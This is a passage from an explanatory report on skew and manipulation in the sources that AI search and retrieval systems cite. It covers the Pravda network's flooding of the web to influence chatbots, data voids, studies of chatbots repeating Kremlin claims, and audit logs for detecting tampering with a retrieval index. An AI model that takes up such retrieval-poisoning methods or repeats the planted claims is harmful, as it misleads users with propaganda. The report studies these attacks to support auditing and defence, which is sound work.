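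Readers may not notice a skew in sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the outlets' lean nor their quality had a statistically significant association with which answer people preferred. An operator who relies on complaints would probably learn little about one-sided citations.

Web traffic is one baseline for judging how concentrated a system's citations are. Carragher and Carley found that citations by seven AI systems were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated among outlets as traffic was, and 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated among owners. They also report that the systems preferentially cite a country's state-controlled outlets when the question is in that country's language. But traffic measures popularity, and the most popular outlets may not represent the balance of evidence on a given question.

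*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that one domain supplied 28.6% of the citations in the Doubao app, and links this to the ecosystem around the video platform Douyin. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin. The app's HHI was 0.094, and that single domain accounts for 87% of it. The citation counts are consistent with ByteDance favouring its own platform, but also with the platform's pages being the easiest for ByteDance's search engine to index.

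Checking for missing sources can be as useful as counting the ones that appear. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a deployed service in Iceland. In 287 answers that used web search, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The outlets it cited had audiences slightly to the right of the population. An auditor without local knowledge would have no reason to expect RÚV in the results. Even an auditor who noticed its absence couldn't tell whether the broadcaster blocks crawlers, ranks badly or has been excluded.

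#### How the available sources change over time

Yang's data cover seven weeks, which is too short to establish a trend, but web crawls go back further. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Bryan Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media pages in the FineWeb crawls, which developers use to train language models. They divided the outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as RT.

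In the English crawls, controlled outlets published 39% of the state media pages in 2013, about 60% in mid-2024 and 93% in mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last increase to publishers who opted out of web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. These percentages are based on 2025 labels for every year, but with 2022 labels the controlled outlets' share still rises from 33% to 82%.

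All state media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for questions on which they provide much of the coverage. The shift also shows that a collection can become lopsided without anyone planting or removing pages to influence answers. Independent publishers who wanted to protect their work had the same effect on the balance as a censor would have had by deleting it. An auditor who compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of such an index would find a sudden skew and might suspect manipulation.

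### The Pravda network and Russian state media

The Pravda network is the most studied attempt to influence chatbots through their sources. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard counted 150 websites in the network. They republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves. If each site supplied an equal number of passages, the entropy of the passages' sources would be 7.2 bits when counted by website and 0 when counted by network.

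NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test a month later and found far fewer such answers. Maristany de las Casas asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine more generally and counted citations of Russian state media, websites linked to intelligence agencies and covert operations. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation, and Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* summarises the results. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

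| Test | Material | Result | Was the content false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them | Yes |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site | Yes |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages, 300 answers | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source | The study did not grade it |
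| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives, five models | 16.6% of answers could spread the claims; 52% rejected them | Yes, or unfounded |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim | False or contested |

The rates depend heavily on the questions, so they don't form a trend. GDI looked for the hardest cases, and "repeated" includes answers that went on to reject the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 20%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for combining repeated claims with flagged ones, using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set. Demos used some older models, including one that OpenAI says is no longer in use.

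#### Targeting or a lack of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues compare two explanations for why answers cite Pravda sites. One is grooming, in which someone floods the web with material for language models to absorb. The other is a *data void*, a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming explained the citations, Pravda sites should appear in answers to many kinds of question. Of the 34 answers that cited one, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts about similarly obscure claims. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

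This is good evidence about when chatbots cite the network but weaker evidence about intent, since someone trying to influence chatbots would do well to choose topics with no competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Lawfare describes some cases as unintended results of false stories spreading online and others as direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

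The two explanations can both be right, because an operator can intend to influence chatbots' answers and mostly fail. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes the broadcaster NDR's analysis of the network's German site. The site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. NDR's journalist concluded that the articles were meant mainly for chatbots, yet chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries.

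Blocking known websites may not solve the problem. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers with the list, compared with 30 without it. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to establish a difference. Other pages may have carried the same claims, as the Azerbaijani site carried RT's article.

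#### Cases closer to selection

Two of the studies come closer to manipulation with true passages. Maristany de las Casas varied the wording of the questions and found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a position, and 24% for requests for evidence on one side, such as a list of war crimes by Ukrainians. Even an accurate answer to that last kind of request would be one-sided, but the user chose the side, and the study did not check which of the cited statements were true.

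Li and colleagues tested how state media affects answers about territorial disputes. When a system retrieved a country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the media was in English for foreign readers. The sources differ partly in emphasis. On Crimea, Russian outlets stress who controls the territory, while Ukrainian outlets stress whose territory it is under international law. A passage on either point can be accurate, so a system that retrieved only one kind would mislead readers even if every sentence were true. However, Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment and did not limit the articles to true ones.

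### Why no audit has confirmed a case with true passages alone

None of these investigations confirms that anyone has manipulated a deployed system with true passages alone. This is weak evidence that such manipulation doesn't happen, because most of the investigations could not have detected it. NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, Demos and GDI all started with false or contested claims and checked whether chatbots repeated them. There is no equivalent list of true facts that someone has tried to hide.

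Suppose an auditor suspects that the city has manipulated a RAG system's answers about its congestion charge. She finds five favourable passages on five sites, all accurate. To confirm manipulation, she would need a baseline for comparison, proof that the sites are connected or that pages have disappeared, and evidence of intent. Starting an investigation is easier when a claim is false, because investigators can search for its exact wording and trace it to the first site that published it.

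The Pravda network was unusually visible because it has 150 similar websites, publishes in large volumes and repeats claims that fact-checkers already track. A press office with five well-edited pages would have none of these features. Audits are therefore more likely to find crude campaigns with false content, and we can't estimate from published cases how common careful campaigns are.

### What an outside auditor cannot see

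AI search products usually show links with their answers. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating these links as a complete record of retrieval, and refers to work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a model visited from those it cited. The gap can be large, as it was in Chen and Koudas's test of ChatGPT. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 had two ways of searching and that one produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of the answers.

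Pages that the model never received are harder to examine. An outsider can't tell whether a finding on lost sales ranked sixth, ranked two-hundredth or is no longer in the index. Rephrasing the question may retrieve it, but if it never appears, the outsider still can't tell whether it was ranked too low or removed. Maristany de las Casas says that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether grooming happens on a large scale.

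24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian media in the last quarter of 2025. This traffic data shows that real users follow such links, but not what they had asked or what else the answers contained.

The operator could keep records that would fill many of these gaps.

| Record | What an auditor could learn | What would still be missing |
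|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log: the rewritten queries, the full ranking and the passages that reached the model | Whether the unfavourable findings ranked just below the top five | Pages that are no longer in the index |
| Index log: the date, source and reason for each addition, change and removal | Sudden batches of new pages, and deletions | Pages that the crawler never collected |
| Retriever log: each version of the model and its settings | When someone altered the ranking | Bias in a retriever that nobody altered |
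| Provenance record: a passage's publisher, owner, funder and original source | Common ownership and reposted articles | False declarations and secret payments |

With the full ranking and the index, an auditor could separate the bias of the available material from the bias that the ranking adds. In the city's case, the auditor might find in the index log that an administrator removed five pages in one afternoon, all unfavourable. That would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than any statistic on the remaining passages.

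The log must also be hard to rewrite, since the operator may have manipulated the results. One method stores each entry with a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. If an outside organisation receives the latest hash each day, it can later detect edits to the log's history, but not events the operator never recorded.

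Such records raise privacy problems. Retrieval logs contain people's questions, which can reveal illnesses or political views, so auditors may have to work with aggregated data, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest for research on how people use chatbots. A public list of removed pages would also defeat the purpose of the right to erasure. The operator could publish only the number of removals and the reason for each, and let an auditor inspect the pages in confidence.

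Even a complete index log covers only the pages that the crawler collected. If the newspaper that reported the lost sales blocks crawlers, its report never enters the index, so the resident never sees it and an auditor finds no deletion in the log.
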